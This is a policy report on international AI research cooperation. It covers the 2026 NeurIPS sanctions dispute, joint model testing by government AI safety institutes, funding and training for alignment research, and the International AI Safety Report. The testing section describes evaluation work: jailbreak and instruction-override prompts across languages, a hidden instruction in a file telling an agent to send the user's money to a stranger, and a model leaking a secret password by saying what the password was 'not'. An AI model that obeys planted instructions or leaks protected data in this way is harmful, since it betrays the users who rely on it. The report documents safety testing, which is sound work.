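The CCF had reacted similarly in 2019, when the IEEE stopped Huawei employees from reviewing papers. The US Commerce Department had just put Huawei on the Entity List, and the IEEE feared that sending unpublished papers to Huawei staff would break export controls. Those controls exempt fundamental research, and the Commerce Department then clarified that they did not cover peer review, which settled the matter.

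The NeurIPS dispute ended without a government ruling. The foundation reinterpreted its own obligations, and OFAC has issued no similar statement. *The NeurIPS Sanctions Controversy* concludes that the 2026 solution is more fragile, because the foundation could change its mind if OFAC became stricter. A return to the full original rule seems unlikely, since a ban on trading Huawei's securities has nothing to do with reviewing its papers. The foundation has more room to change how it treats people with looser ties to an SDN.

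### What happened after the apology

In April, CAST was still refusing to recognise NeurIPS 2026 papers, according to The Wire China's *The AI Science Separation* (2026). The CCF had threatened to delist the conference only if the rule stayed. Myhuiban, a website that lists academic conferences, still shows the 2026 meeting as class A, which is weak evidence that the CCF did not delist it.

Chinese researchers had until early May to decide whether to submit. One told The Wire China that the decision was difficult because co-authors in different regions and companies had different priorities. A former area chair said that many colleagues had decided not to submit, fearing that a NeurIPS paper would look "politically incorrect" and damage their careers.

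These interviews suggest that some people stayed away, but the conference grew anyway. *NeurIPS 2026* (Sokolov and Kogan, 2026) reports 7,896 accepted main-track papers in 2026, about 49 percent more than the year before, but gives no breakdown by country. A rough calculation rules out a complete Chinese boycott. If about 40 percent of the 2025 papers came from China, the rest of the world produced about 3,200, and would have needed roughly two and a half times as many to reach the 2026 total alone. Growth elsewhere could still hide a partial boycott.

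The CCF downgraded the International Joint Conference on Artificial Intelligence (IJCAI) from class A to class B, yet IJCAI's 2026 meeting received more than 4,000 Chinese submissions, over 60 percent of the total. Leiphone infers that people overestimate how much the CCF's classes influence researchers. The inference holds only if authors knew about the downgrade when they submitted. Submitting to a downgraded conference also carries less political risk than ignoring a public call for a boycott.

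### Why the 2026 meeting is in three cities

NeurIPS is holding its December 2026 meeting in Sydney, with smaller meetings in Atlanta and Paris. The organisers cite size and access as their reasons. About 35,000 people are attending, and NeurIPS (2026) says its main goal in allocating places is "fair access to participants worldwide". NeurIPS had already planned to meet in Sydney when the dispute began, so it did not choose the city in response.

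Meeting outside the United States helps people who can't get an American visa. Roudi, who was born in Iran, has never attended NeurIPS, partly for this reason. But other countries refuse visas too. IJCAI met in Bremen, Germany, in August, and a vice-chair of its programme committee told Leiphone that many Chinese researchers were absent because the consulate in Guangzhou had rejected their applications.

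Moving the conference abroad would not free it from US sanctions, because the foundation that runs it would still be American. Some researchers therefore proposed in March that the foundation itself should leave the United States. Roudi and Zador both favoured moving conferences abroad.

### Open science or separate conferences

The quick reversal encourages people who think open science can withstand political rivalry. Researchers in several countries objected, and within four days Huawei's scientists were eligible again. The conference has also given a Chinese institution more prominence by inviting Tie-Yan Liu, who heads the Zhongguancun Academy in Beijing and formerly helped run Microsoft Research Asia, to speak in Sydney on 8 December. According to NetEase's *NeurIPS 2026 首度跨三洲办会！刘铁岩成国内高校院所特邀演讲第一人* (2026), he would be the first person working at a mainland Chinese university or research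 institute to give an invited talk at the main venue.

China's role in running the conference is still much smaller than its share of the papers. Researchers from Peking University and the Chinese company Ant Group are on the 2026 organising committee, but the foundation's 2025 board had no member from a mainland Chinese institution. Lijun Wu, a Chinese member of the organising committee, wrote after the dispute, "We cannot always tie our destiny to rules formulated by others."

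Others expect the dispute to speed up the growth of separate Chinese conferences. In April, CAST and other national bodies were asking organisers how to make Chinese AI conferences more competitive. In July, one such conference, WAICA, met for the first time as part of Shanghai's World AI Conference, with Andrew Yao as chair. Jin (2026), in *姚期智领衔、首度亮相WAIC的学术平台，为何刚出道就对标A类论文*, reports that Tencent, SenseTime and several other companies will treat a student's WAICA paper like a class A paper when they recruit. That gives students a reason to submit before the conference has earned a reputation.

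WAICA is still tiny. It accepted 57 of 282 valid submissions, while NeurIPS accepted more than a hundred times as many papers. WAICA also has international ties, since eight of its accepted papers came from abroad and the international publisher Springer Nature is publishing all 57. Its organisers may well have begun planning before March, so the dispute probably did more to draw attention to WAICA than to bring it about.

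The two research communities also began to separate earlier. Marina Zhang, who analysed 1.4 million publications for a study described by The Wire China, found that joint AI research between China and the United States peaked in 2019 and that research networks were forming one cluster around each country. Mengye Ren of New York University, who was a NeurIPS communications chair in 2025, told the magazine that people now worry about whether even to give a talk at a Chinese university, a concern that correcting the handbook does little to address.

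The growth of NeurIPS and the size of WAICA in 2026 suggest that most researchers still want to publish where the rest of the field does. The foundation's reversal is weaker evidence that researchers could resist American law itself, because the foundation dropped only restrictions that the law did not require. If the US government put a leading Chinese university on the SDN list, the foundation would probably have to refuse its papers, however many reviewers resigned.

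## Joint model testing by government AI safety institutes

Since 2024, several governments have tested AI models together through their AI safety institutes. These institutes measure what advanced models can do, such as whether they can help with a cyberattack, and how well the models' safeguards work. Most institutes cannot stop a company from releasing a model, and they depend on companies for access to unreleased ones. Britain founded the first institute in 2023, and the United States soon followed.

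In November 2024, nine countries and the European Union launched the International Network of AI Safety Institutes in San Francisco. *UK, US, EU Authorities Gather in San Francisco to Discuss AI Safety* (Jackson, 2024) reports that the members signed a mission statement and reviewed the results of a first joint test. The network includes Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States, but not China.

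In December 2025, the network changed its name to the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, and Britain became its coordinator (UK government, *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*). *Global AI safety network latest to drop 'safety' from name* (Hersey and Yoo, 2025) links the new name to a "re-focus" of the group's priorities. Its two leading members had already dropped "safety" from their own names. The British body became the AI Security Institute in February 2025, and the American one became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation that June. Both now put more weight on threats to national security, such as cyberattacks and biological weapons, and the American centre also examines Chinese models as a possible security risk. This focus makes it easier for the institutes to work with intelligence agencies,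 but it limits how much of their findings they can share.

### Three institutes, one model, different scores

The International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving International Testing of Foundation Models* describes the network's first exercise, a trial run in October and November 2024. The American, British and Singaporean institutes all tested Llama 3.1 405B, an open-weight model from Meta. They wanted to compare their methods rather than learn anything new about Llama, so they used public tests that were already too easy for the best models. One test, GSM8K, consists of school maths problems. Another, SQuAD 2.0, asks questions about short texts, some of which do not contain the answer, to see whether the model will make one up.

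| Institute | GSM8K (% correct) | SQuAD 2.0 (F1 score) | Instructions for SQuAD 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Singapore | 89.9, corrected to 96.2 | 77.5 | Basic, with four worked examples |
| United Kingdom | 94.8 | 73.3 | Basic, with no examples |
| United States | 96.4 | 82.7 | Detailed, with step-by-step reasoning |

On GSM8K, Singapore and the United States gave the model the same eight worked examples, but their scores were 6.5 percentage points apart. The institutes shared their code, read the model's answers together, and traced the gap to limits on answer length and to how their software picked out the final answer. A length limit can cut a model off before it finishes its reasoning, and software can miss a correct answer in an unexpected format. After Singapore made a correction, all three scores were within 1.6 points of each other.

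On SQuAD 2.0 the institutes chose different instructions on purpose. The Americans spent extra time refining theirs and scored 9.4 points more than the British with the same model. (An F1 score rewards an answer for including the right words and leaving out wrong ones.)

The American institute ran a third test in 14 languages. Llama did best in English and much worse in Swahili and Yoruba, but the worked examples were all in English, which may have lowered its scores in the other languages.

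These gaps are a problem for any shared safety standard. Suppose governments agree to restrict every model that scores 80 percent or more on a test of dangerous knowledge. If the scores varied as they did on SQuAD 2.0, the United States would restrict a model that Britain and Singapore approved, even though all three had followed the standard. A government could also help its own companies' models pass by deliberately testing them badly.

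A usable standard therefore has to specify the instructions, length limits, number of attempts and scoring method, as well as the test and the threshold. For dangerous abilities, it should probably use the highest score any competent tester obtains, since a determined attacker will also try to get the most out of a model. The institutes discussed registering their methods before testing, which would at least stop anyone adjusting the method to suit the result.

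### Ten languages in February 2025

For the second exercise, the members agreed on much more of the method in advance. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) describes the main part, which Singapore and Japan led. The institutes tested two open-weight models, Mistral Large and Google's Gemma 2, in ten languages ranging from English and French to Kiswahili and Telugu. They translated more than 6,000 prompts. Some were requests for help with crimes, privacy violations or copyright infringement, and others were attempts to trick the model into ignoring its instructions. Singapore ran all the tests on its own software, Moonshot. Another language model judged each answer, and speakers of each language checked its judgements.

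The human checkers accepted 85.1 percent of one model's answers on average and 73.7 percent of the other's. In every language, both models scored within about 10 to 15 percentage points of their English results. Some gaps within these averages were much larger. In Japan's own tests, for example, attempts to trick one of the models succeeded 63.7 percent of the time in Japanese and 26.3 percent in English.

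The averages overstate the AI judge's reliability. It disagreed with people on 18.9 percent of the Japanese answers and 15 percent of the Telugu ones. Japan published a detailed breakdown for one set of 800 answers. People found 111 of them unacceptable, and the judge caught only 52 of those. It never rejected an answer that people had accepted, so all its mistakes about acceptability made the models look safer than they were.

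Most often, the judge approved answers that began with a warning but then gave harmful information. In one French test, the model was supposed to keep the password "Delta012" secret. It replied that it could not reveal the password but could remind the user that the password was not "Delta012", and the judge counted this as a success.

Translation also changed what some prompts tested. One prompt was meant to test whether a model would help someone infringe the copyright of T. S. Eliot's *The Waste Land*. The Canadian institute pointed out that the copyright had expired in Canada in 2016, so helping would be legal there. A shared test of illegal behaviour must either be adapted to each country's laws or use only acts that are illegal everywhere.

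Britain led a smaller part on cybersecurity. According to the International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving Methodologies for AI Model Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2025), the British institute ran Mistral Large on Cybench, a public set of hacking tasks, and on an internal test that France had developed. The French test had 13,000 prompts, and the model attempted each one ten times. Japan and South Korea translated hacking tasks to see whether the language affected the model's abilities.

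All the members agreed on the instructions before testing began and analysed the cybersecurity results with Inspect, the British institute's software. This spared them the long search for discrepancies that they had needed in November. However, a fault in one institute's software can now affect everyone's results. Japan and Australia guarded against this in the language tests by rerunning the Japanese and Mandarin prompts themselves.

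### AI agents in July 2025

The third exercise tested agents, AI systems that carry out tasks with tools such as email or a web browser. The United States did not take part. The network published the results to coincide with a meeting in Vancouver, according to the European Commission's *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise* (2025). *International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) is the full report.

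Singapore led tests of AI agents for fraud and leaks of private information, with 156 tasks in each of nine languages. In some tasks, the user openly asked the agent to commit a crime. In others, the request was harmless, but a file the agent had to read contained a hidden instruction, such as to send the user's money to a stranger. In a third group, the user unknowingly made a risky request, such as to post a list of tweets, one of which contained a password.

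The agents passed far fewer of these tests than the chatbots had passed in February. A large closed model passed 46 percent on average and a smaller open-weight one passed 23 percent. The two exercises used different models and tasks, so their results are not strictly comparable. The pass rate is a poor measure of danger on its own, because an agent failed a harmless task if it refused or could not use the tools. In English, agents failed about 30 percent of the harmless tasks because they could not carry them out.

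In the Canadian institute's tests, agents often completed a harmful task in English but only part of it in Farsi, because they struggled with tools that contained Farsi text. The institute concluded that the agents were less capable in Farsi rather than more careful, and expected them to become less safe in that language as their abilities improved. A government that approved a model based on such a result would have to retest every later version.

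Even within this one report, Canada's institute puts the larger model's pass rate in English at 57.1 percent, while France's puts it at 60 percent. The two institutes may have differed in how they treated tasks that nobody could score.

Britain led the cybersecurity tests, which it ran with Australia and the EU's AI Office. The tasks were hacking puzzles in which the agent had to find a hidden piece of text. With the standard instructions, the better of two open-weight models solved about two-thirds of the puzzles in a set called Intercode, but only about a tenth of those in Cybench. Changing the instructions did not significantly affect the scores. Neither did removing a single tool, because the agents usually found another way to do the same thing. Doubling the amount of text that an agent could process, from 2.5 million to 5 million tokens (short pieces of text), hardly helped.

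Faults in the tests may have mattered more. The instructions for one puzzle were to open a file called "encrypt.txt", but its real name was "encrypt.py". This mistake alone caused four of ten attempts to fail. An automated search found signs of technical faults in 13 percent of one model's failed attempts and 40 percent of the other's. Some of these attempts might have failed anyway, but an institute that looked only at the final score could easily take a failure caused by a typing error as proof that a model cannot hack.

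### Who runs the tests

Member institutes have played unequal roles in joint testing. In *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?*, Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues (2026) recorded what each institute did in all three exercises. The institutes that led an exercise also ran the models and built the tools for analysing the results. Australia, France, South Korea and the EU's AI Office ran tests or variations of their own in the third exercise. There is no record that Kenya or Canada ran a model in any of the exercises.

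In February, Kenya checked and analysed the answers in Kiswahili, and by July it was also writing new tasks on phishing and impersonation, types of fraud that its researchers considered important. Singapore still ran those tasks and scored them with its own tools. The AI judges in that exercise were least reliable in Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili. Adan and colleagues recommend that every participant have direct access to the models and lead at least one part of the work.

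The records do not show why the members divided the work as they did, so Kenya and Canada may have preferred a smaller role. Still, an institute that only translates prompts and checks answers learns less about running an evaluation and cannot repeat the test when a new model comes out. Canada's smaller role suggests that a lack of money is not the only cause.

The exercises seem to have stopped, or at least stopped being published. Adan and colleagues, writing in November 2026, found none published after July 2025. AI has advanced a great deal since then, so the published results describe agents much weaker than today's.

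### British and American testing before release

Britain and the United States have cooperated more closely with each other than with the rest of the network. In late 2024 their institutes jointly tested OpenAI's o1 and an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet before the companies released them. The tests covered biology, cyberattacks and software development. In its own exercises, the network has named only open-weight models, which anyone could already download.

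Testing before release is useful because the developer can still fix a problem or delay the launch, but it requires much more trust than testing afterward. Companies have to agree to give testers access to a valuable product, as Anthropic and OpenAI did with the American institute in August 2024. Testers who examine a model's knowledge of weapons may need security clearances, since some of the facts needed for a good test are classified. Britain and the United States have exchanged intelligence since the Second World War and already have rules for handling each other's secrets. A country without such a relationship would need years to build one.

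### American controls on access in 2026

In June 2026 the American government showed that it could interrupt this work even for its closest ally, when the Commerce Department blocked foreign access to Anthropic's two newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, days after their release. Officials had reportedly found ways around the models' safeguards (Chow, 2026, *US blocks foreign access to Anthropic's newest AI models over security risks*). Anthropic responded by switching off both models for all customers (Day, 2026, *White House Bars Foreign Nationals From Anthropic's 'Mythos' AI*).

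The British government lobbied for an exemption, according to Ingham (2026), in *Cut off from the world's most powerful AI, Britain leans on Trump*. Two weeks after the ban, Washington let Anthropic supply some "trusted" American companies, according to the South China Morning Post's *US eases ban on AI model Mythos feared to aid cyberattacks* (2026). The first easing therefore benefited American businesses before allied governments.

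In early September Anthropic released its next model, Mythos 5.1, without giving it to the British institute. This was its first such release, according to *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute* (Jones, 2026). Later that month the White House asked Anthropic and OpenAI to keep their new models from the British testers until American officials had examined them. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models from UK's AI* (Kelly, 2026) attributes this report to Politico, which traced the request to the Office of the National Cyber Director.

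Deccan Chronicle's *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (2026) reports that the US government wanted to make sure American systems were secure before partners received the models. That concern is reasonable if a model can find software weaknesses faster than anyone can repair them. But it is a weak reason to make British testers wait, because the companies had already launched the models on 22 September. Customers could already use them, and any British test would come too late to influence the release.

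A senior American official told Politico that reviewing models in the United States first had been the policy for "every new frontier model". If so, earlier American reviews must have left the British institute enough time for its own tests, since Anthropic had not released a model without British testing before September.

By 11 October the Trump administration had reversed the request and American companies could again give Britain early access, according to a Telegraph report summarised in The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models: Report* (2026). The episode still showed how much the British institute depends on Washington. It has its own staff, software and money, but most of the models it needs to test before release belong to American companies, and a White House request was enough to put its access in doubt.

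### China's AI safety body

China's equivalent of these institutes, the China AI Safety and Development Association, made its international debut in Paris in February 2025, around the time of the AI summit there. It is a coalition of existing organisations, including Tsinghua University, the Shanghai AI Laboratory and the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, rather than one government laboratory with its own testers. A foreign institute would probably have to run any joint test with one of these members, and it is unclear which of them could make promises on behalf of the Chinese government.

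The three published exercises list no Chinese participant. Australia reran the Mandarin tests in February 2025, and Canada analysed the Cantonese ones using the laws and customs familiar to people from Hong Kong living in Canada. Chinese and foreign specialists do meet elsewhere; Xue Lan, for example, helped lead the group that wrote the Singapore Consensus.

### Inviting China or testing in parallel

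The best argument for including China is that many of the world's leading open-weight models are Chinese, and companies around the world build products on them. The network says it wants internationally recognised methods for measuring AI. If Chinese developers use different methods, foreign governments will not know how to interpret their safety results. The 2024 trial run found large differences even between three friendly institutes that met every week.

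Opponents reply that a rival can learn from a good test which dangerous abilities a model has and how to bring them out. Most of the network's published work carried little risk of this because it relied heavily on public tests and open-weight models, though some of it, such as France's internal hacking test, was more sensitive. The British and Singaporeans learned even from the harmless reading test how the Americans had obtained a higher score from the same model. Those methods were already public, but members might stop sharing newer ones if China took part.

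Full membership for China is also politically unlikely. The United States missed the third exercise, and in 2026 it hesitated to let even Britain see new models early. If China joined, the United States might well leave, and the network would lose the government that controls access to most frontier models.

Parallel testing avoids many of these problems. An American and a Chinese team could agree on an open-weight model, a public test and the settings, run the test separately, and exchange their scores and the model's answers. Neither would need access to the other's computers or unreleased models, and each could check the other's results by repeating the test on an identical copy of the model. Singapore, which already runs tests in Mandarin and has good relations with both countries, could organise the comparison.

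Joint tests on open-weight models would cover only part of what governments worry about, because these models are less capable than the most advanced ones. Testing whether a model helps with biological weapons would also be unsuitable, since the answers the teams exchange could contain dangerous information. The two teams could sensibly begin with fraud, leaks of private data and resistance to hidden instructions, where both governments want reliable products and the network has already solved many of the practical problems.

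## Paying for and training AI safety researchers across borders

Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) also pays outside researchers to work on AI safety. It leads the Alignment Project, a fund open to applicants worldwide and backed by the British, Canadian and Australian governments and by American companies and charities. Alignment research is the part of AI safety research concerned with making AI systems do what people intend and keeping them under human control. Governments can fund this research together more easily than they can test models together, because nobody has to show a partner an unreleased model. Finding people who can do the work is harder, and much of the training and many of the jobs are in a few cities.

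### What the Alignment Project pays for

The fund opened in July 2025 with just over £15 million, a large sum for the field. Open Philanthropy, the field's biggest charitable funder, had spent about $12 million on technical alignment projects the year before, by Transformer's calculation in *UK launches £15 million AI alignment project*. By February 2026 the fund had grown to £27 million, according to UK AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*. OpenAI gave £5.6 million of this, and the other backers include Microsoft, Anthropic and Amazon Web Services.

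OpenAI's *Advancing independent research on AI alignment* argues that AI developers are best placed to do research that needs frontier models and a lot of computing power, while outsiders can test ideas that fit no company's plans. It adds that OpenAI's money does not influence which projects are selected.

Grants range from £50,000 to £1 million. If the whole £27 million went to the 60 winning projects, the average would be £450,000. A grant can include cash for salaries, credit for cloud computing and advice from one of the institute's researchers. The launch announcement, reprinted in Boston University's *Andrea Lincoln appointed to expert advisory board* (2025), offered up to £5 million of computing in total. Most projects last six months to two years, according to UK AISI's *How to apply*.

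The Alignment Project is open to researchers of any nationality, but UK AISI's *The Alignment Project Clarification Questions* (2025) lists rules that favour established researchers at wealthy institutions. The lead applicant needs an employment contract with the host institution for the whole grant, so most doctoral students can join a project but not lead it. The fund does not pay for training because it expects teams to have the necessary skills. It normally pays monthly in arrears, which is easy for a large university to manage but could be difficult for a small group in a poorer country. The grant also ends if the lead researcher moves to another university, including one abroad.

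Each funder can apply its own criteria and contract terms. Brooks (2026) reports in *CIFAR commits $1M to global AI safety initiative* that the Canadian partner, a research organisation called CIFAR, used its money for four researchers at Canadian universities, who each get $165,000 for one year and possibly a second. This reduces free-riding, since a government can join an international fund and still spend its own contribution at home. It also makes the fund less international than its list of partners suggests, because the partners find and judge projects together but some of their spending is closer to coordination than collaboration.

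### Who applied and who won

The first round drew more than 800 applications from 466 institutions in 42 countries. Assessors shortlisted 101, helped those applicants improve their proposals, and funded 60. The funded projects come from only eight countries, according to the UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development*, which does not name the countries.

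This shows that opening a fund to the whole world is not enough to spread its money widely. It does not prove that the assessors were biased. Only about 7 percent of applications succeeded, so a country that sent five applications of average quality had roughly a two-in-three chance of winning nothing.

The winners include economists at Yale and MIT, the four Canadian researchers and several groups at Stanford. Stanford MS&E's *MS&E faculty among AI Alignment Project awardees* describes two of the Stanford projects, one of which will build a mathematical model of how training can produce a dangerous AI system. Another winner is LawZero, a nonprofit founded by Yoshua Bengio, who is on the fund's advisory board. UK AISI says it considers conflicts of interest from the first stage of assessment. At least six of the board's seven members work in North America.

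One Canadian project shows why this kind of research is easy to share. Bei Jiang of the University of Alberta is studying how to measure very rare failures in language models. If a model gives a dangerous answer once in a million requests, a test with 10,000 requests has only a 1 percent chance of catching one. To be 95 percent confident that the true rate is below one in a million, testers would need about three million requests in a row without a failure. Jiang plans to adapt statistical tools that other fields use for rare events. A Chinese company could use the results to measure how often its model fails, but would learn very little about how to build a stronger one.

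### The second round that did not open

When the government announced the winners in February 2026, it promised a second round that summer. The fund is now closed. UK AISI's *The Alignment Project* states, without giving a reason, that a similar programme is unlikely in 2026, though the institute expects to offer other academic grants.

Several members of the team that ran the fund, including the institute's chief scientist Geoffrey Irving, have meanwhile started a nonprofit called Resolution, with its main office in Berkeley, California. It is unclear whether their departure caused the cancellation, but it shows how much a government programme can depend on a few specialists.

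Resolution's *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving* reports that a single American charity is initially paying for all of this. Of the $160 million, $52 million depends on hiring and on how much computing the group needs. The whole grant is more than four times the size of the Alignment Project and was confirmed six weeks after the first conversation. A coalition of governments, companies and charities can hardly match that speed. But the Alignment Project's money went to 60 projects in eight countries, while most of the new grant will go to one organisation, which has only a small budget for funding others.

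### How people enter the field

Since the Alignment Project expects its teams to be already trained, newcomers need another way into the field. One of the main routes is MATS, a nonprofit that pairs new researchers with experienced mentors for 10 to 12 weeks. More than 700 people have taken part since 2021, according to MATS's *We build the field of AI safety*. MATS has offices in Berkeley, London and Washington, and in autumn 2026 it moved to three groups of fellows a year.

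For the group starting in January 2027, MATS offers fellows a stipend of $6,400 a month, plus housing, meals, travel and up to $16,000 a month of computing for technical projects. Over three months, the stipend and computing cost at most about $67,000 per fellow, before housing and staff. The average Alignment Project grant would cover about nine fellows at that rate. Fellows who do well can apply for another 6 to 12 months of funding, and about 80 percent of applicants get it.

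| | Alignment Project, first round | MATS, summer 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Applications | More than 800 | About 2,200 |
| Reached the final stage | 101 | About 600 |
| Selected | 60 projects | About 120 people |
| Success rate | About 7% | About 5% |

In summer 2026, MATS used a language model to screen out the weakest applications and score the rest, before mentors ranked the finalists. MATS says its fellows come from around the world but does not publish their nationalities, so outsiders can't tell how many come from China, India or Africa.

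MATS has also started a residency for experienced researchers, with offices in the same three cities. It lasts 6 to 24 months and pays between $155,000 and $285,000 a year. The residency could draw senior researchers away from universities elsewhere, but it also gives them an alternative to working for an AI company.

### How many people work on AI safety, and where

MATS estimates that "a few thousand people" work full-time on AI safety worldwide. It argues that the field would be more than ten times larger if AI matched the safety staffing of other high-risk industries, and gives figures of 3 percent for frontier AI, 10 percent for nuclear energy and 50 percent for pharmaceuticals. If these are shares of each industry's staff, matching nuclear energy would require about three times as many people, so only the comparison with pharmaceuticals supports a more than tenfold increase. MATS trains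 safety researchers, so it has an interest in showing a shortage of them.

Even the rough estimate shows how much the field relies on a single programme. MATS says that 79 percent of its alumni work in AI safety and security, which is about 550 people. If the field has between 3,000 and 5,000 people worldwide, these alumni make up between a tenth and a fifth of it.

The estimate has no breakdown by country. The Emerging Technology Observatory's counts of papers are a rough substitute, and they show that nine of the ten largest producers of safety research are in the United States. The counts probably understate the US share of safety researchers, because American AI companies publish only part of their work.

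### Why researchers outside a few cities have fewer chances

Visas affect even a 12-week fellowship. MATS advised fellows in an earlier group who were from countries in the US Visa Waiver Program to use that scheme, which took three days to process and allows a stay of 90 days, long enough for the whole fellowship. Singaporeans can use the waiver, but Chinese and Indian citizens need a visa, which can take much longer. *MATS Summer 2026 Fellow*, a listing for the programme, gives London as the fallback for anyone who cannot get an American visa. That is sensible, but most of that summer's mentors were in the United States, so a fellow in London has fewer chances to meet them.

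Access to frontier models is a longer-lasting problem. Resolution expects that companies will keep some of their best models from the public for long periods, and that they may refuse to share them with independent groups that lack strong security. Governments may also block access, as the American government did to foreign users of Anthropic's models in June 2026. Resolution cites the cost of security as one reason to build a single large organisation. A university group in Nairobi or Jakarta has little chance of meeting the companies' security standards, however good its researchers are, but it can still work on theory or open-weight models.

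These obstacles reinforce one another. Researchers move to Berkeley or London because the mentors, jobs and models are there, and funders then find most of the strong applicants in the same places. To change this, a fund would probably have to pay for both jobs and training in other countries. The Alignment Project can pay for salaries abroad but not for training.

### China and Singapore

China has a substantial safety research community, including groups at Tsinghua University and the Shanghai AI Laboratory. These researchers have contact with Western colleagues mainly through joint papers and expert meetings, not shared training. The Alignment Project's rules do not exclude applicants in China, though applicants would have to pass its checks on organisations. No Chinese public body funds the project. A Chinese student who wins a place at MATS needs a visa, and a senior researcher may now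 also need the Chinese government's permission to leave the country.

Singapore has closer links to both sides, as its part in the joint model tests and the Singapore Consensus shows. It does not back the Alignment Project either. It would be a good place for a joint fellowship for Chinese and Western researchers, since a mentor from Beijing or London could teach there without anyone needing an American visa.

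### Whether these programmes help companies build stronger models

Critics object that safety programmes supply trained staff to the companies racing to build more powerful AI. The evidence on where people go is incomplete. In 2025 MATS gave a combined count of more than 200 alumni at employers including Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI, nonprofits and the British institute. An older survey, *MATS Alumni Impact Analysis*, found three alumni who said they worked on capabilities. Two of them were at Anthropic, working on pretraining, the first and largest stage of building a language model.

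Such a small number of people makes little difference to a large company. But the survey counts only people who describe their own work as capabilities research, and safety research can also advance capabilities. Irving played an important early role in developing reinforcement learning from human feedback, the standard example of a safety method that also made models more useful. The Alignment Project itself is funding Eva Silverstein and Surya Ganguli at Stanford to develop a training method whose results are easier to predict, and they will also test whether a related change makes training faster and improves performance.

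The objection applies more to fellowships than to grants. A fellow can join any company afterwards, while a grant pays someone to stay outside the companies for a year or two. Resolution wants to remain independent partly because it may need to warn the public that alignment is failing, which is easier from outside. But cutting the fellowships would not stop the companies from hiring. They can pay far more than a nonprofit, and would probably recruit people less interested in safety.

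### Whether they train a rival's researchers

Another objection is that a foreign fellow may take valuable skills home to a rival country. But three months of mentoring teaches much less than a doctorate or a job at a leading AI company, and MATS selects people who already have many of these skills. When it scored applicants for experimental research in summer 2026, research skills counted for half of the mark and technical ability, mostly in machine learning and software, for another 35 percent. Someone who scores well enough to get in can probably already help train models.

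In a 2025 survey of MATS alumni, 32 people credited the programme with improving their research or technical skills, 30 mentioned a stronger CV and 24 mentioned professional connections. MATS warns that the respondents were mainly successful alumni. Connections with Western researchers may be useful to both countries if the fellow goes home, because they give each side someone to call about an accident or a surprising result.

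The risk depends more on the project than on the fellow's nationality. MATS covers subjects from mathematical theory to protecting model weights and testing whether biological AI models have dangerous abilities. A researcher from a rival country could study theory or rare failures with little risk, but a programme would have good reason to restrict work on biological weapons or on a company's actual defences. Bucknall and colleagues apply the same test to joint research. Restricting fellows by project would exclude far fewer people than a ban by nationality.

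### What AI researchers mean for human ones

Resolution plans to have AI agents do much of its research. It argues this became realistic in 2026, because agents can now write and run experiments and because AI has begun to settle open problems in mathematics, such as a conjecture by Paul Erdős about distances between points. It will spend much of its money on computing. It plans to employ 40 to 80 people within two years, and does not currently intend to hire anyone who still needs substantial mentoring.

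If agents can run experiments cheaply, there is less reason to train thousands of people to run them. People who can choose a good question and notice a subtle mistake become more valuable, because each of them can direct many agents. Resolution thought at its launch that the best human researchers still had better judgement than AI, and warned that errors in work that relies on judgement can be very hard to catch. AI has improved since, and nobody knows how long those researchers will keep their advantage.

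People have acquired this judgement through years of junior research under a mentor. An organisation that hires only experienced researchers saves time now but doesn't train new ones. Resolution acknowledges that it may reduce opportunities for younger people and would like others to create posts for them. If advanced AI arrives within a few years, as Resolution expects, a short fellowship is a better investment than a new doctoral programme, whose first graduates might finish too late.

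Agents could also change where safety research happens. A small team in a country with few mentors could use them to run experiments that once needed a large laboratory, if it could afford the computing power and had access to good models. A fund that wants to support researchers outside the United States and Britain might therefore do more by paying for computing power and negotiating access to models than by bringing a few more people to Berkeley.

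## The International AI Safety Report and the UN scientific panel

Experts from rival countries can also cooperate by reviewing published research together. In an international scientific assessment, they read existing studies, judge how strong the evidence is and write a summary for governments. Governments may nominate experts or comment on drafts. Because the experts work from published research, nobody has to reveal secrets or let a foreigner examine an unreleased model. Two such assessments now cover AI. Yoshua Bengio, who helped steer the Singapore Consensus, chairs one and co-chairs the other.

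### How experts write the International AI Safety Report

Governments at the 2023 Bletchley Park summit asked for the International AI Safety Report, and the first edition appeared in January 2025. The second, by Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), came out on 3 February 2026, shortly before that year's AI summit in India, according to PR Newswire's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks* (2026). The British government commissioned it, as IISD's *Expert Report Identifies AI Risks, Recommends Solutions* notes. Britain's AI Security Institute runs the secretariat with Mila, Bengio's research institute in Montreal.

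A team of more than 30 people drafts the International AI Safety Report, and specialists comment on early versions. A combined draft then goes to a panel of government nominees, a group of senior researchers, and reviewers from companies and civil society. The nominees give only technical feedback, and the writers decide which comments to accept.

Twenty-nine countries nominated someone for the second edition, as did the European Union, the United Nations and the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy democracies. The Chinese government made a nomination, but the American government did not. American researchers still helped to write the text, and Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and OpenAI reviewed it. None of the 18 companies that sent comments was a Chinese developer, though two professors at Tsinghua University, Andrew Yao and Ya-Qin Zhang, were senior advisers.

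Bengio has final responsibility for the text, and a disclaimer states that it does not necessarily represent the views of any particular writer, adviser or government. Where the evidence is unclear, the report gives a range of possibilities. For example, it says AI progress before 2030 could plausibly slow down, continue at its recent pace, or speed up dramatically because AI starts to accelerate AI research. A minister can't tell from this range how many experts expect each outcome. To help with this, the second edition adds more specific scenarios and forecasts.

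It also covers fewer subjects than the first. Bengio and the other writers dropped bias, privacy, copyright and environmental damage to concentrate on risks from the most capable models, partly because a new UN body was going to cover the broader questions.

### The United Nations panel

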